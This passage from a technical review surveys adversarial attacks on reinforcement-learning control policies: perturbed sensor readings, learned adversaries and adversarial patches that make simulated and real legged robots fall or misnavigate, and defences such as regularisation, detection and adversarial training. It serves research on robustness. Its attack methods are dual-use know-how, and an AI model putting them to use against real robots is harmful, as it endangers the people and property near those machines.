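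a ~ π(· | ν(s)), then s′ ~ P(· | s, a)

An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic policy that is best in every state. Under attack, there may be no policy that is best in every state, and acting at random can help. Zhang and colleagues gave an example with three states and two actions. The policy that is best without an attacker collects no reward under attack, because the attacker can always show it a false state that leads it to take the wrong action. A policy that picks either action with equal probability in every state collects half the maximum return, because it ignores its observations and the attacker cannot mislead it.

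For a fixed victim, however, a strongest attacker does exist, and finding it is a reinforcement-learning problem. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, treated the victim as part of the attacker's environment. The attacker sees the true state s, its action is the false observation ŝ, and its reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed. Its transition probabilities are:

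P̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) P(s′ | s, a)

Any reinforcement-learning algorithm can then train the attacker. Training requires running the victim many times and recording its rewards, but not access to its gradients. Unlike the attacks above, this one can also plan ahead, so it may let the victim take a good action now if that leads to a worse situation later.

Zhang and colleagues showed in a small grid world that the weakness can occur without a neural network. Their victim used an exact lookup table, but an attacker who could shift the victim's apparent position by one cell made it repeatedly walk into a trap.

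A learned attacker has to output one number for every input, which is manageable for Ant's 111 readings but not for an image. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) found that such an attacker hardly affected a DQN policy for Pong, which still scored 20 out of 21. In the paper's own attack, PA-AD, a learned "director" chooses the direction in which to push the victim's action. An "actor", which is an optimisation routine rather than a network, then uses the victim's gradients to find the perturbation that pushes the action furthest in that direction. The director therefore has to explore only the possible actions, not every pixel. With the same bound of 0.0002, PA-AD brought the Pong score down to −21, the lowest possible. That bound is a twentieth of one brightness level, so the attack would work only by changing values in the program's memory.

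The table gives their average returns in MuJoCo, against PPO policies without any defence.

| Task | ε | No attack | Random noise | Maximal action difference | Robust Sarsa | Learned attacker | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
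| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

These results show that small errors can ruin a simulated controller. PA-AD was the strongest attack in three of the four tasks, though it had the advantage of access to the victim's weights. The negative returns come from robots that ran the wrong way. Low positive returns are harder to interpret. In Walker2d, the robot normally earns one point for each step it stays upright, for up to 1,000 steps, so a return of 1,086 could mean that it fell or that it stood almost still.

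Random noise alone reduced this Walker2d policy's return by a third, whereas at the same bound it reduced the return of the policy in the 2020 experiments by 3%. Policies trained with the same algorithm can evidently differ greatly in how fragile they are, so one policy's result is not enough to judge the whole method.

### Attacking the whole action distribution of a driving policy

More recent work has shifted from walking to navigation. *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attacks policies for a simulated racing car in three tasks: reaching a goal, pressing buttons and driving in circles. The policies take readings from a lidar (a laser distance sensor), an accelerometer, a speedometer, a gyroscope and a magnetometer, and they output a velocity and a steering angle.

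Common attacks draw one action from the policy and try to move it. Duan and colleagues argue that this wastes effort when many neighbouring actions are nearly as good. Their attack, DAPGD, compares the complete distributions before and after the perturbation, using the Bhattacharyya distance:

J = −ln ∫ √(π(a | ŝ) π(a | s)) da

The distance is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it grows as their overlap shrinks. The attacker starts with a small amount of random noise and takes 50 or 100 gradient steps to increase the distance, which requires access to the policy's weights.

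With ε at 0.1, the best version of DAPGD reduced the average reward by 23% in the goal task, 21% in the circle task and 41% in the button task. The strongest older attack reduced it by 22%, 20% and 28%. The gain is substantial only in the button task, and in the goal task it is smaller than the variation between runs. The average margin of 22.03% that Duan and colleagues report compares the size of DAPGD's drop with the best older attack's drop, and is not the share of reward that the car lost.

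The new Bhattacharyya distance may also differ less from maximal action difference than it seems. If the policy's spread is the same in every state, the distance is exactly one eighth of the squared shift that maximal action difference maximises, so both objectives favour the same perturbations. They can favour different ones only if the attacker can change the spread as well as the centre.

The car lost much less reward than the walking bodies, perhaps because a car can often recover from a moment of bad steering, while a walker may fall. The inputs and bounds differed, so a firm comparison is not possible. The car also had to avoid hazards, but the published results give only the average reward, so they do not show how often the attacks caused collisions.

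### Attacking image-based control without the weights

A policy that controls joints from camera images combines the many inputs of an Atari policy with real-valued actions. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SEBA*, attacked such policies with black-box access. Their attacker can send the policy images, see its actions and observe the rewards. The attack trains four networks:

- A world model learns from recorded runs to predict the next image and reward, so that the attacker can practise without running the simulator.
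- A shadow critic learns how much return the victim collects while under attack.
- A generator turns each clean image into a perturbation that lowers the shadow critic's estimate.
- A discriminator tries to tell clean images from altered ones, which pushes the generator towards changes that are hard to see.

Training alternates between the shadow critic and the generator. Once it is over, the generator needs no further queries to the victim.

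The attacks targeted policies trained on five MuJoCo tasks with DrQ-SAC, an algorithm for learning control from images. Each attack could change every pixel by up to eight brightness levels (8/255).

| | No attack | Projected gradient descent | SimBA | Learned attacker | PA-AD | SEBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs the weights | – | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Cheetah Run | 859 | 151 | 52 | 272 | 147 | 2 |
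| Walker Walk | 944 | 343 | 69 | 631 | 324 | 36 |
| Walker Run | 718 | 118 | 33 | 326 | 186 | 17 |
| Reacher Hard | 871 | 232 | 3 | 593 | 45 | 0.3 |
| Hopper Stand | 850 | 2 | 5 | 332 | 25 | 1 |
| Victim queries in training | – | none | none | 4 million | 4 million | 800,000 |
| Victim queries per step of the attack | – | 20 | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Projected gradient descent repeats the fast gradient sign step several times, and SimBA tries changes and keeps those that help the attack. SEBA removed at least 96% of the return in every task. The two attackers that had done best on joint readings did poorly on images, because they had to learn over about 21,000 pixel values.

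SEBA also needed only 160,000 steps in the simulator, compared with 4 million for each of those two. Without the world model, it needed 800,000 and did about equally well. At fifty decisions a second, 160,000 steps would take a real robot 53 minutes, not counting time lost to falls. Someone who owns an identical robot could feasibly do this. It would be much harder for an outsider, because the attacker also needs an interface that accepts altered images and some way to measure the reward.

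In another test, the attacker tried to force one chosen output, such as the command to a single joint, into an interval covering a tenth of its range. SEBA succeeded in 91% to 99% of cases, depending on the task, compared with 37% to 77% for projected gradient descent. An attacker with this much control could direct some of a robot's movements as well as make it fail.

The Atari victims were policies trained with Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. SEBA cut the score from 34 to 10 in Freeway, from 21 to 3 in Pong and from 8,858 to 982 in Alien, using 80,000 simulator steps and 400,000 victim queries. PA-AD cut the scores further, to 6, −21 and 443. The Atari policies held up better against SEBA than the controllers did, and the Pong policy still won its games. The controllers lost almost all of their score, so real-valued actions evidently offer little protection in themselves.

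### Training a policy to keep its action steady

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tried to defend policies by attacking them during training, using the attack that lowers the critic's value. The defence failed badly. A Walker2d policy that trained under attack half the time scored −11 even when it was not being attacked.

Policy regularisation is one proposed defence. For each state the policy visits in training, the algorithm estimates the most that a false observation within the bound could shift the action, and adds a penalty in proportion to that shift. The policy learns to give similar actions for similar observations. The algorithm can search for the worst observation with noisy gradient steps, which may miss it, or calculate an upper limit on the shift, which never underestimates the shift but may overestimate it.

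The justification is a theorem about the state-adversarial process. It states that an attack can lower the expected return by at most α × D, where D is the largest change the attacker can cause in the action probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, and

α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × (largest reward in one step)

With the usual γ of 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest reward. Two discounted returns can never differ by more than 200 times that reward, so the theorem gives a tighter limit only if D is below about 0.01. The theorem explains why steadier actions should help, but it guarantees very little in practice.

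Regularisation did help in control tasks. Under the worst of five attacks, an ordinary Humanoid policy scored 884 and the best regularised one scored 6,074. The regularised policy also scored higher when neither was attacked. Stronger attackers then showed its limits. The table shows how successive defences for Ant performed in tests by Sun and colleagues, with ε set to 0.15.

| How the policy trained | No attack | Robust Sarsa | Learned attacker | PA-AD |
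|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5,687 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |
| Policy regularisation | 4,292 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| In alternation with a learned attacker | 5,359 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 |
| In alternation with PA-AD | 5,469 | 4,124 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

In the third row, Zhang and colleagues combined regularisation with a policy that remembers earlier observations, which can help it cope with false ones. Memory was not enough without training against an attacker. Each defence seemed to work until someone built a better attacker, so the 2,986 in the last row is best read as the result against the attacks known in 2021. Ant is the most extreme case. On HalfCheetah, the regularised policy kept 2,512 of its 3,632 points under PA-AD, but even without an attack it scored only about half of the ordinary policy's 7,117.

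Tekgul and colleagues tested regularised policies only on games. These policies were trained for a perturbation bound (ε) of 1/255, or about 0.004. In Pong, the policy still won 21–0 under every attack at an ε of 0.01, but at 0.02 it lost under every attack, by an average of 15 to 21 points. The Freeway policy's score fell more gradually, from 30 points without an attack to about 29 at 0.02 and 21 at 0.05. Tekgul and colleagues found that training with larger bounds led to poor performance.

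The failures in Pong occurred outside the bound that the policy had trained for, but Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, found weaknesses within it. Using a slower attack that searches for the smallest effective change, Korkmaz altered the actions chosen by regularised Atari policies with perturbations below 1/255. These perturbations varied more smoothly across the image than the ones that fooled ordinary policies, which suggests that the training changed which perturbations the policies were vulnerable to, as well as making them less vulnerable.

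The result does not contradict the certificates that regularisation can provide, because each certificate covers only a particular state, and many states have none. Certificates are weaker still for control, where they can bound how much a torque will change but not how that change will affect the body.

### Detecting an attack from the order of actions

A defender can also leave the policy unchanged and monitor it for signs of an attack. AD³, a detector by Tekgul and colleagues, uses only the policy's actions. In normal play, some actions tend to follow others, and an attack changes these patterns. AD³ estimates how likely each action is to follow each other action from 12 clean episodes, then uses another 24 to set a threshold for normal variation. During play, it computes the same statistics for the current episode and raises an alarm if they stay too far from the usual pattern for too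 long.

In Pong, AD³ detected all five attacks on all three kinds of policy without a false alarm. In Freeway, its detection was perfect for 12 of the 15 combinations of attack and policy. It did worst in Breakout, where a policy under attack can lose within 112 steps, before the detector's statistics have stabilized. For one attack on the DQN policy in Breakout, it detected a fifth of the attacked episodes, and four fifths of its alarms were false. An attacker who knows about the detector can also perturb fewer frames, though this does less damage.

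Tekgul and colleagues did not test AD³ on Walker2d or Humanoid, and it would need changes to work there. AD³ counts which action follows which, so it needs a short list of possible actions. Each Walker2d action sets six torques, so even ten levels per torque would give a million actions and a trillion pairs of consecutive actions. A designer could track each joint separately, but would then miss changes in how the joints work together.

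AD³'s alarm can also come too late for a robot. In Pong, AD³ ignores the first 400 steps and then evaluates the episode over a 200-step window. For a robot making fifty decisions a second, those 600 steps take 12 seconds, and a walking robot can fall much sooner. Tekgul and colleagues also counted a game as saved whenever the alarm came before the end, because the policy could suspend play. A walking robot could fall if it simply froze mid-stride, so it would need a safe way to stop as well as an alarm.

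## Trained adversaries that make legged robots fall

The strongest attackers in the MuJoCo experiments learned from their victims' failures, but they could also write false readings directly into the victim's program. The attacker in *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) has no such access. It controls an opponent in a simulated contest and can change what the victim observes only by moving the opponent's body.

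### An opponent that wins lying down

The attacks targeted policies that an earlier team had released for two-player games between bodies simulated in MuJoCo. Each policy receives the positions, speeds and contact forces of its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints. The policies had trained for 680 to 1,360 million steps by self-play, practising against past versions of their opponents. Developers use self-play partly to make a policy robust to many styles of play.

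Gleave and colleagues froze a victim's weights and trained an opponent against it by reinforcement learning. The frozen victim was part of the opponent's environment, as in the learned attacks on sensor readings. The attacker could play the victim as often as necessary but had no access to its weights. The opponent's only reward came at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie. Training took 20 million steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the victims, and about eight hours on four processor cores.

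In the game You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to cross a line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The normal blocker won 47% of games, while the adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without touching it. In a penalty shoot-out, the adversarial goalkeeper also stayed on the ground.

In the sumo game, a wrestler that falls loses, so the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than the best normal opponents won.

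The victims had never met an opponent on the ground, but that alone does not explain their failures. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games in sumo and You Shall Not Pass. They won 30% to 50% in the shoot-out, so that game is weaker evidence. A more direct test showed that the adversary in You Shall Not Pass won through what the runner observed, not by getting in its way. Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a fixed, typical starting position. This blinded runner beat the adversary in 99% of games, although it did worse than before against the normal blocker, which now won 78%.

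Controlling more of the victim's inputs seemed to help the attacker. A humanoid opponent determines 24 of those inputs and a four-legged Ant only 15, and adversaries won far less often in sumo between Ants. This fits the linear argument from image recognition, in which small effects add up over many inputs. But an Ant is also much harder to topple than a humanoid, so the lower win rate may not be due to the number of inputs.

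As a defence, Gleave and colleagues trained the runner further against the adversary, which cut the adversary's win rate to around 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. Mixing both opponents in training reduced this loss, though the normal blocker still won 57% of games, up from a little under half. New adversaries trained against the retrained runners won at least as often as the first one had. They used a cruder method, lying where the runner would trip over them, so fine-tuning had apparently removed the weakness to odd postures but left another.

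This attack requires no access to the victim's computer during the game, so it is unusually close to what an outsider could do. Preparing it is harder because 20 million steps, at fifty decisions a second, would take a real robot more than four and a half days of continuous play. An attacker would therefore need a simulator and a copy of the victim to run in it.

### Why the adversary needs its own reward

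A player who falls in sumo loses, so an adversary rewarded for winning learns to make its opponent fall. A robot walking alone has no opponent and no final score, so the attacker has to choose what to reward. One choice, the negative of ANYmal's own walking reward, produced an adversary that never made the robot fall.

Suppose, for example, that a badly disturbed robot receives a reward of −0.5 per step, so the adversary receives +0.5. With a discount factor of 0.99, keeping the robot limping forever is worth 50 to the adversary. A fall ends the episode and is worth 0, so the adversary does best by keeping the robot upright.

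Shi and colleagues instead penalised the adversary for every step the robot survived:

reward = −1 + c₁g + c₂(ωₓ² + ω_y²) + c₃ Σⱼ max(0, |τⱼ|/τⱼ,max − 1)

Here g is −1 when the robot is upright and rises as it tips over, ωₓ and ω_y are the body's roll and pitch speeds, and the last term adds up how far each joint's torque τⱼ exceeds its limit. If the robot walks forever, the adversary now gets a total reward of about −100, so it does better by making the robot fall.

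The other terms guide the search before the adversary has caused any falls, by raising the reward as the robot gets closer to falling. To produce falls, Shi and colleagues set c₁ to 0.1, c₂ to 0.05 and c₃ to 5. The adversary receives −1.1 per step when the robot stands still and upright. If the robot tilts by 60°, rolls at 2 radians per second and overloads one joint by 10%, the reward rises to −1 − 0.05 + 0.2 + 0.5 = −0.35.

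Shi and colleagues tested what happened when they changed or removed parts of the reward.

| Adversary's reward | Training iterations to converge | Did the robot fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 240 | yes |
| Without the tilt and rolling terms | 650 | yes |
| Without the torque term | 720 | yes |
| Without the penalty for survival | 280 | no |
| Negative of the robot's own reward | 320 | no |

The guiding terms make training two to three times faster, but only the survival penalty is essential. Without it, the adversary is presumably again rewarded for keeping the robot up, because the shaking and overload terms add reward only while the episode lasts.

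With different weights, the same method found other kinds of failure. In one, the robot's body hit its own front leg. In another, a knee motor exceeded its torque limit when the robot landed on one foot.

### Keeping the attack smooth

An adversary trained this way tends to jump between its largest positive and largest negative output. The errors of a real state estimator drift more slowly, so Shi and colleagues added a penalty on abrupt behaviour:

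penalty = λ × ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖Wₙ‖

Each W is the weight matrix of one layer in the adversary's network, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The norm ‖W‖ is the most that any output of the layer can change when no input changes by more than 1. The product of the norms is an upper limit on that change for the whole network. If three layers have norms of 2, 3 and 0.5, the product is 3, so when the robot's readings change by 0.1, the attack changes by at most 0.3. Keeping the product small makes the attack change gradually as the robot moves.

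This makes the disturbances more realistic and presumably weaker. The result is more informative about ordinary operation than one from an attack with sudden jumps, but an intruder would have no reason to follow the restriction.

### A hundred people against one network

Shi and colleagues first attacked a deliberately simple ANYmal policy with two hidden layers and the same 48 kinds of input as the Go1 policy described earlier. This was the policy that withstood 1,000 standard push tests but fell every time under the learned adversary's pushes. Both kinds of push were limited to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis, about a fifth of the weight of a 50-kilogram robot.

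Human testers are a better comparison than random pushes, because engineers often look for weaknesses by hand. Shi and colleagues invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to make the simulated robot fall. Each had five minutes with a joystick, and could push the robot and override its sideways and turning commands. Only three succeeded. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers trained a separate adversary that received no joint data and acted only five times a second.

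| | Best volunteer | Second | Third | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time until the fall (seconds) | 4.0 | 5.8 | 11.5 | 1.38 |
| Average roll speed in the fall (radians per second) | 1.77 | 1.53 | 2.80 | 5.04 |

The trial shows that people who know robots can miss a weakness in a hundred short inspections. The policy had not trained against random pushes, which should have made it easier to knock over. However, the volunteers had five minutes, while the adversary had practised at length in simulation, so experts with more time might have succeeded.

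### The competition-proven policy

The second victim policy was a much harder target and rarely fell in the field. Takahiro Miki and colleagues had developed it for rough ground, and the winning team used it in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US government contest for robots in tunnels and caves. The policy has a memory of earlier steps and takes 341 numbers as input, 208 of which describe the height of the ground around the robot.

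The adversary could send false commands (up to 0.5 metres per second and 0.5 radians per second), add errors of up to 3° to the robot's estimate of its orientation, and apply forces of up to 15 newtons to its feet to imitate stumbling and slipping. Fifteen newtons is about 3% of the weight of a 50-kilogram robot. The researchers trained a separate adversary for every combination of these three channels. No channel was enough to make the robot fall on its own, but every combination of two or three was.

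Engineers who test a robot separately against pushes, sensor errors and bad commands could pass it on all three tests and miss a fall caused by a combination of them. The three single-channel adversaries failed, but another training method might find a single-channel attack that works within these limits. The two-channel adversaries succeeded even though they had more possibilities to search through, so combining channels made the task easier.

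An adversary that received the ground heights also used the terrain. On simulated stairs, it turned the robot towards an edge and then made it fall there. On flat ground, it attacked immediately.

### The test on the real robot

For the hardware test, Shi and colleagues used only false commands and orientation errors, because they could not reproduce precisely controlled forces on the feet. ANYmal walked on a flat floor while the adversary's output altered the values the policy received. When the researchers scaled the orientation error down to a maximum of 2°, the attack failed both in simulation and on the robot. At 3° it succeeded in both, although the researchers stopped the real robot as it was tipping over.

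The threshold lay between the same two values in simulation and on the real robot. This agreement is the most important part of the result, because simulated attacks often exploit quirks of the simulator, such as unrealistic contact between foot and floor, and a weakness of that kind would not have carried over. However, the agreement was shown on only one robot and one surface, without a failure rate over many runs.

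An error of 3° is barely more than the robot's own state estimator produced indoors, and Shi and colleagues note that such errors grow on rough or slippery ground. They conclude that the risk of a similar failure in normal use is not negligible. The size of the error supports this conclusion, but it is less clear that its pattern does. In the attack, the errors and the commands followed the robot's movements from step to step, and each made the other more harmful. In normal use, nobody coordinates the estimator's errors with the operator's commands, so they would have to combine this way by chance to cause a similar fall. The experiment doesn't measure how often that happens.

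The researchers injected the errors in software, on a robot they controlled, so the test also doesn't show that an outsider could make ANYmal fall. To repeat the attack, an intruder would need a copy of the policy to train against, live access to the robot's observations, and the ability to overwrite both the orientation estimate and the commands. The test measures how fragile the policy is once someone has all of this. It leaves open whether anyone could produce the same errors from outside, for example by disturbing the IMU.

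*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* suggests that an attacker might watch a robot's stride on video and strike when few feet are on the ground. The survey cites the ANYmal study by Shi and colleagues as evidence that such moments are exploitable. But that study varied the channels and the size of the disturbance, not the phase of the stride, so the video-timed attack remains a hypothesis.

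It is also unclear how much of the weakness comes from the neural network. Shi and colleagues ran the same kind of attack on a conventional controller for the Unitree A1, a smaller four-legged robot. Instead of a trained network, this controller uses model predictive control, which predicts the robot's motion with a physical model and computes the best forces at each step. With the same limits on commands and orientation errors, the adversary made the simulated A1 fall as well. False information at the wrong moment can evidently make a walking robot fall whether or not a network controls it. The Atari perturbations, by contrast, exploit the network's sensitivity to its input.

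### Why random training is not enough

Developers usually prepare walking policies for the real world with domain randomisation. The simulator randomly varies friction, body mass, sensor noise and outside pushes during training, so that the policy learns to cope with a range of conditions. Policies trained this way cope much better with ordinary disturbances, and the training might also give some protection against disturbances chosen by an adversary.

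Shi and colleagues trained a policy against random pushes of up to 100 newtons, which changed five times a second. A learned adversary with the same maximum force still made the robot fall. The random training did help, because the adversary needed more force than it did against a policy trained without random pushes. Training the policy further against the adversary raised the required force again.

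The likely explanation is that random disturbances rarely form a harmful sequence. Suppose a robot falls only if ten pushes in a row each come from the right one of four directions. Random pushes would produce that sequence about once in a million attempts. A real robot can fall in more than one way, so random pushes would succeed more often than this, but training with random disturbances still seldom includes the sequences that an adversary would choose.

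*Keep on Going* gives a starker comparison on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. Its adversary and the random disturbances had the same perturbation space and maximum sizes. The table gives the percentage of successful runs.

| How the policy trained | Under random disturbances | Under the learned attack |
|---|---|---|
| Without disturbances | 77.3% | 0% |
| With domain randomisation | 94.4% | 0% |
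| Against the learned attack | 97.4% | 95.7% |

The second and third policies look almost equally good under random disturbances, but the learned attack separates them completely. A developer who reports only the first column could easily mistake a fragile policy for a robust one.

### Repairing the policy, and attacking it again

Shi and colleagues used their adversary to repair the competition policy. They continued training it in simulation, with a 5% chance that the adversary, using all three channels, would replace the usual random disturbances. They kept this probability low because a policy under constant attack becomes overcautious.

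The researchers then trained new adversaries against the repaired policy, but these failed even with the limit on orientation errors raised from 3° to 5°. On the real robot, the repaired policy also withstood the attack while an operator added further disturbances. It recovered on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original policy quickly lost its balance.

The repair had little effect on performance. On four types of simulated terrain, the average error in following the commanded speed changed by between −0.006 and +0.008 metres per second. Average joint torque fell by 1.76 newton-metres on rough ground and changed by less than half a newton-metre elsewhere. Some of the defended MuJoCo policies in the previous section did considerably worse, losing a large part of their normal return.

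The failed re-attack is encouraging but does not prove safety. Reinforcement learning usually settles on one strategy per run, and Shi and colleagues say they cannot guarantee finding every weakness. Their adversaries also did not alter the 208 ground heights, which the researchers suspect are vulnerable too.

Their own tests on the simple policy show how a repair can miss a similar weakness. In one, the first adversary could push the robot towards only one side. After the researchers repaired the policy, a new adversary that could push both ways made the robot fall by pushing it towards the other side. In another, the policy had trained only with pushes from roughly in front or behind. The first adversary exploited leftward pushes, and the repaired policy then failed under rightward ones. A second round of repair made it more resistant to pushes in both directions. Repeated attack and repair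 can therefore make a policy more robust, but each round tests only the disturbances that the researchers allow.

A test of a repaired policy should at least use disturbances that were not used in training. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) does this, generating new action perturbations to evaluate Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant. But new disturbances of the same type don't test the policy against an attacker who changes method, as Gleave's second set of adversaries did.

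*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* examines attackers that are free to change methods. AI coding agents wrote attack programs and defensive filters for a simulated G1, and revised them over eight rounds after studying the other side's code. The walking policy stayed the same. The defended robot reached its goal in only 11 of 90 episodes with attacks that had stopped the undefended robot. Individual repairs worked, but the attackers switched to other messages or stayed just below the filter's limits. These attackers had access to the robot's internal messages and far more freedom than Shi's adversary, so the robot's low success rate does not contradict the successful repair of ANYmal.

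### Attacking only at the weak moments

The adversary in *Keep on Going* has a further restriction. At each step it decides whether to interfere at all, and pays a fixed price λ every time it does:

total reward = (reward for destabilising the robot) − λ × (number of steps attacked)

A higher penalty for attacking makes the adversary attack less often, so it has to learn when the robot is vulnerable as well as what to change. The adversary did nothing while a simulated G1 walked on flat ground towards a flight of stairs, then interfered for a few steps as the robot prepared to climb, and the robot fell. It also attacked more often on difficult terrain than on flat ground, and more often during dances than during simple walking.

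Two other 2025 papers describe attacks that choose which inputs to perturb rather than when to perturb them. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* and *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* use a learned mask to concentrate the perturbation on part of the observation. Both papers test their attacks on four-legged robots in the RaiSim simulator.

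The humanoid adversary attacks rarely, but it can alter much of the control system when it does. *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, lets it change the body readings, the measured ground heights, the policy's output, the gains of the low-level controller and the joint torques. The adversary also receives information that the real robot's sensors do not provide. An intruder with all this access could switch the motors off, so the adversary makes more sense as a training tool than as a model of a likely attacker.

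An adversary that attacks selectively is more useful for training than one that attacks at every step. Policies trained under constant attack became so cautious that, without disturbances, they performed worse than policies trained with domain randomisation. Selective attacks left more training time for normal walking, and the resulting policies lost less of this undisturbed performance. Performance improved as the penalty on attacking, λ, rose from 0.001 to 0.1, then declined as λ rose to 10, because the adversary had almost stopped attacking.

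The trained policies then ran on a real G1. The researchers tried each type of terrain 50 times with each policy.

| Terrain | Domain randomisation | Selective adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 54% | 90% |
| Stairs | 47% | 84% |
| Gravel | 71% | 93% |
| Sand | 73% | 90% |
| Grass | 82% | 95% |

The average success rate rose from 65% to 90%, a relative gain that *Keep on Going* describes as a 40% improvement. In a 120-second dance, the policy trained with domain randomisation lost its balance after 65 seconds, while the adversarially trained one finished. *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025) reports a similar result for a two-legged robot. Without adversarial training, that robot's success rate fell to 12% under the strongest noise in its commands.

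These are good reasons to train against an adversary even if nobody ever attacks the robot. However, the 95.7% success rate under attack comes from simulation. The real G1 was tested on stairs, sand and choreography but never against the adversary, so these results don't show that it would resist an attack.

As of December 2026, no published hardware test appears to have used a learned adversary to attack a humanoid's walking policy. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists only simulators as the test platforms for SA-RL, RAT and IMAP, three learned-adversary attacks on small control networks. A hardware test would be expensive because a humanoid has further to fall than ANYmal and is harder to catch.

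The physical setting for Gleave's contest now exists, though. In *RoboStriker*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained boxing policies by self-play and ran them on real G1 robots. Each policy takes as input the positions of the opponent's fists and torso relative to its own, so an opponent can change those inputs by moving. The policy chooses among movements that a second network learned from professional boxers rather than commanding the joints directly, and this greatly reduced falls in simulation. That restriction might also limit the reactions that an opponent's strange posture can provoke, but the project aimed to win bouts, not to find the opponent that a fixed policy handles worst.

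## Misleading a navigating robot through its surroundings and sensors

The boxing robots described above receive their opponent's position directly as a list of numbers. A robot navigating a building or open airspace often has to work out where things are from camera images, laser scans or satellite signals. Whether an outsider can change where the robot goes by interfering with these inputs depends on the design of the navigation system.

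### How an error reaches the wheels

Many robots navigate with a chain of separate programs. Perception detects objects, localisation estimates the robot's position, planning chooses a path, and control follows it. An end-to-end policy replaces most of this chain with one network that turns observations directly into movements.

*RVN-Bench* (2026), a test of visual navigation, includes two well-known end-to-end policies, ViNT and NoMaD. Both learned by imitation from recordings of several kinds of robot. In each, an image network condenses the camera images and passes the result to a Transformer, the type of network used in large language models. ViNT predicts the next movements directly from the Transformer's output, while NoMaD uses a diffusion model, which starts with random numbers and refines them into a sequence of movements. Published attacks on either policy are hard to find, which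 may only mean that few researchers have tried to attack them.

In a modular system, an error has to pass through several programs before the robot moves wrongly. *SoK* draws on 121 papers about cars, ground robots and drones to trace the paths these errors take.

| Stage | Absorbs the error if | Passes it on or enlarges it if |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor fusion | another sensor outweighs the false reading | the false reading dominates |
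| Object tracking | the false object appears in too few frames | it appears often enough for the tracker to fill the gaps |
| Motion prediction | the false track is unsteady | a steady track seems to lead into the vehicle's path |
| Planning | the false object is irrelevant to the chosen path | it seems to block the path |

The later stages of a driving system can turn a harmless sensor error into a dangerous one. Making a false car appear within 5 metres of a modern laser sensor is difficult, and a stationary false car further away gives the vehicle no reason to brake hard. But if the distant car seems to move, the tracker can follow it, the prediction program can extend its path into the vehicle's lane, and the planner then brakes.

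*SoK* leaves out end-to-end systems, which have no separate program to reject a false object before it affects the movement. Only the network's training and closed-loop feedback can limit the resulting error. The policy may correct a single wrong turn, but a pattern fixed to a wall can keep causing the error for as long as it stays in view.

Many systems combine learned and conventional components, such as a learned detector feeding a conventional planner or a conventional estimator feeding a learned policy. A successful attack on such a system may therefore reveal nothing about the policy itself.

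### Hiding the object a robot is looking for

In object navigation, a robot has to find a named object, such as a bed, in an unfamiliar home. Chen, Tu and colleagues (2024) attacked this task in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation* using adversarial patches, visible patterns that mislead a network when its camera captures them. They put the patch on the target object so that the robot would fail to recognise it.

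The attacked system was modular and used Mask R-CNN, a published network, to outline and label objects in images. The attackers used this detector's weights to optimise the patch against it, not against the part of the system that chose where to go.

A patch designed for one camera angle may fail from another, and a navigating robot approaches from many. The attack therefore optimises the patch over many views at once:

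1. Place virtual cameras in circles around the object, at several distances, and keep the views in which the detector recognises it confidently.
2. Render the object with the patch from each of these views, using software that can also calculate how every patch pixel affects the image.
3. Adjust the patch's colours to increase the detector's average error over the views, and repeat this 100 times.
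4. Keep the colours fixed and optimise the patch's opacity in the same way.

In symbols, the attacker looks for the patch P that solves

maximise the average over views v of L(f(R(P, v)), y)

where R renders the scene, f is the detector, y is the correct answer and L is the detector's error. A wrong label makes up 70% of L, and three errors in locating the object make up 10% each.

The patch's opacity starts at 0.6, so each point shows 60% of the patch's colour and 40% of the object's. Optimising the opacity was meant to make the patch less conspicuous, but it also made the attack stronger. In a test on a television, the detector missed the object in 19% of views without a patch, 89% with optimised colours and 98% with optimised opacity as well.

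The navigation tests took place in Habitat, a simulator of home interiors. The table shows how often the robot found each object. The camouflage comes from an earlier attack and changes the texture of the whole object.

| Target | No attack | Camouflage | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Plant | 93.75% | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Bed | 94.11% | 94.11% | 94.11% |
| Chair | 100% | 100% | 83.33% |
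| Sofa | 100% | 100% | 78.57% |
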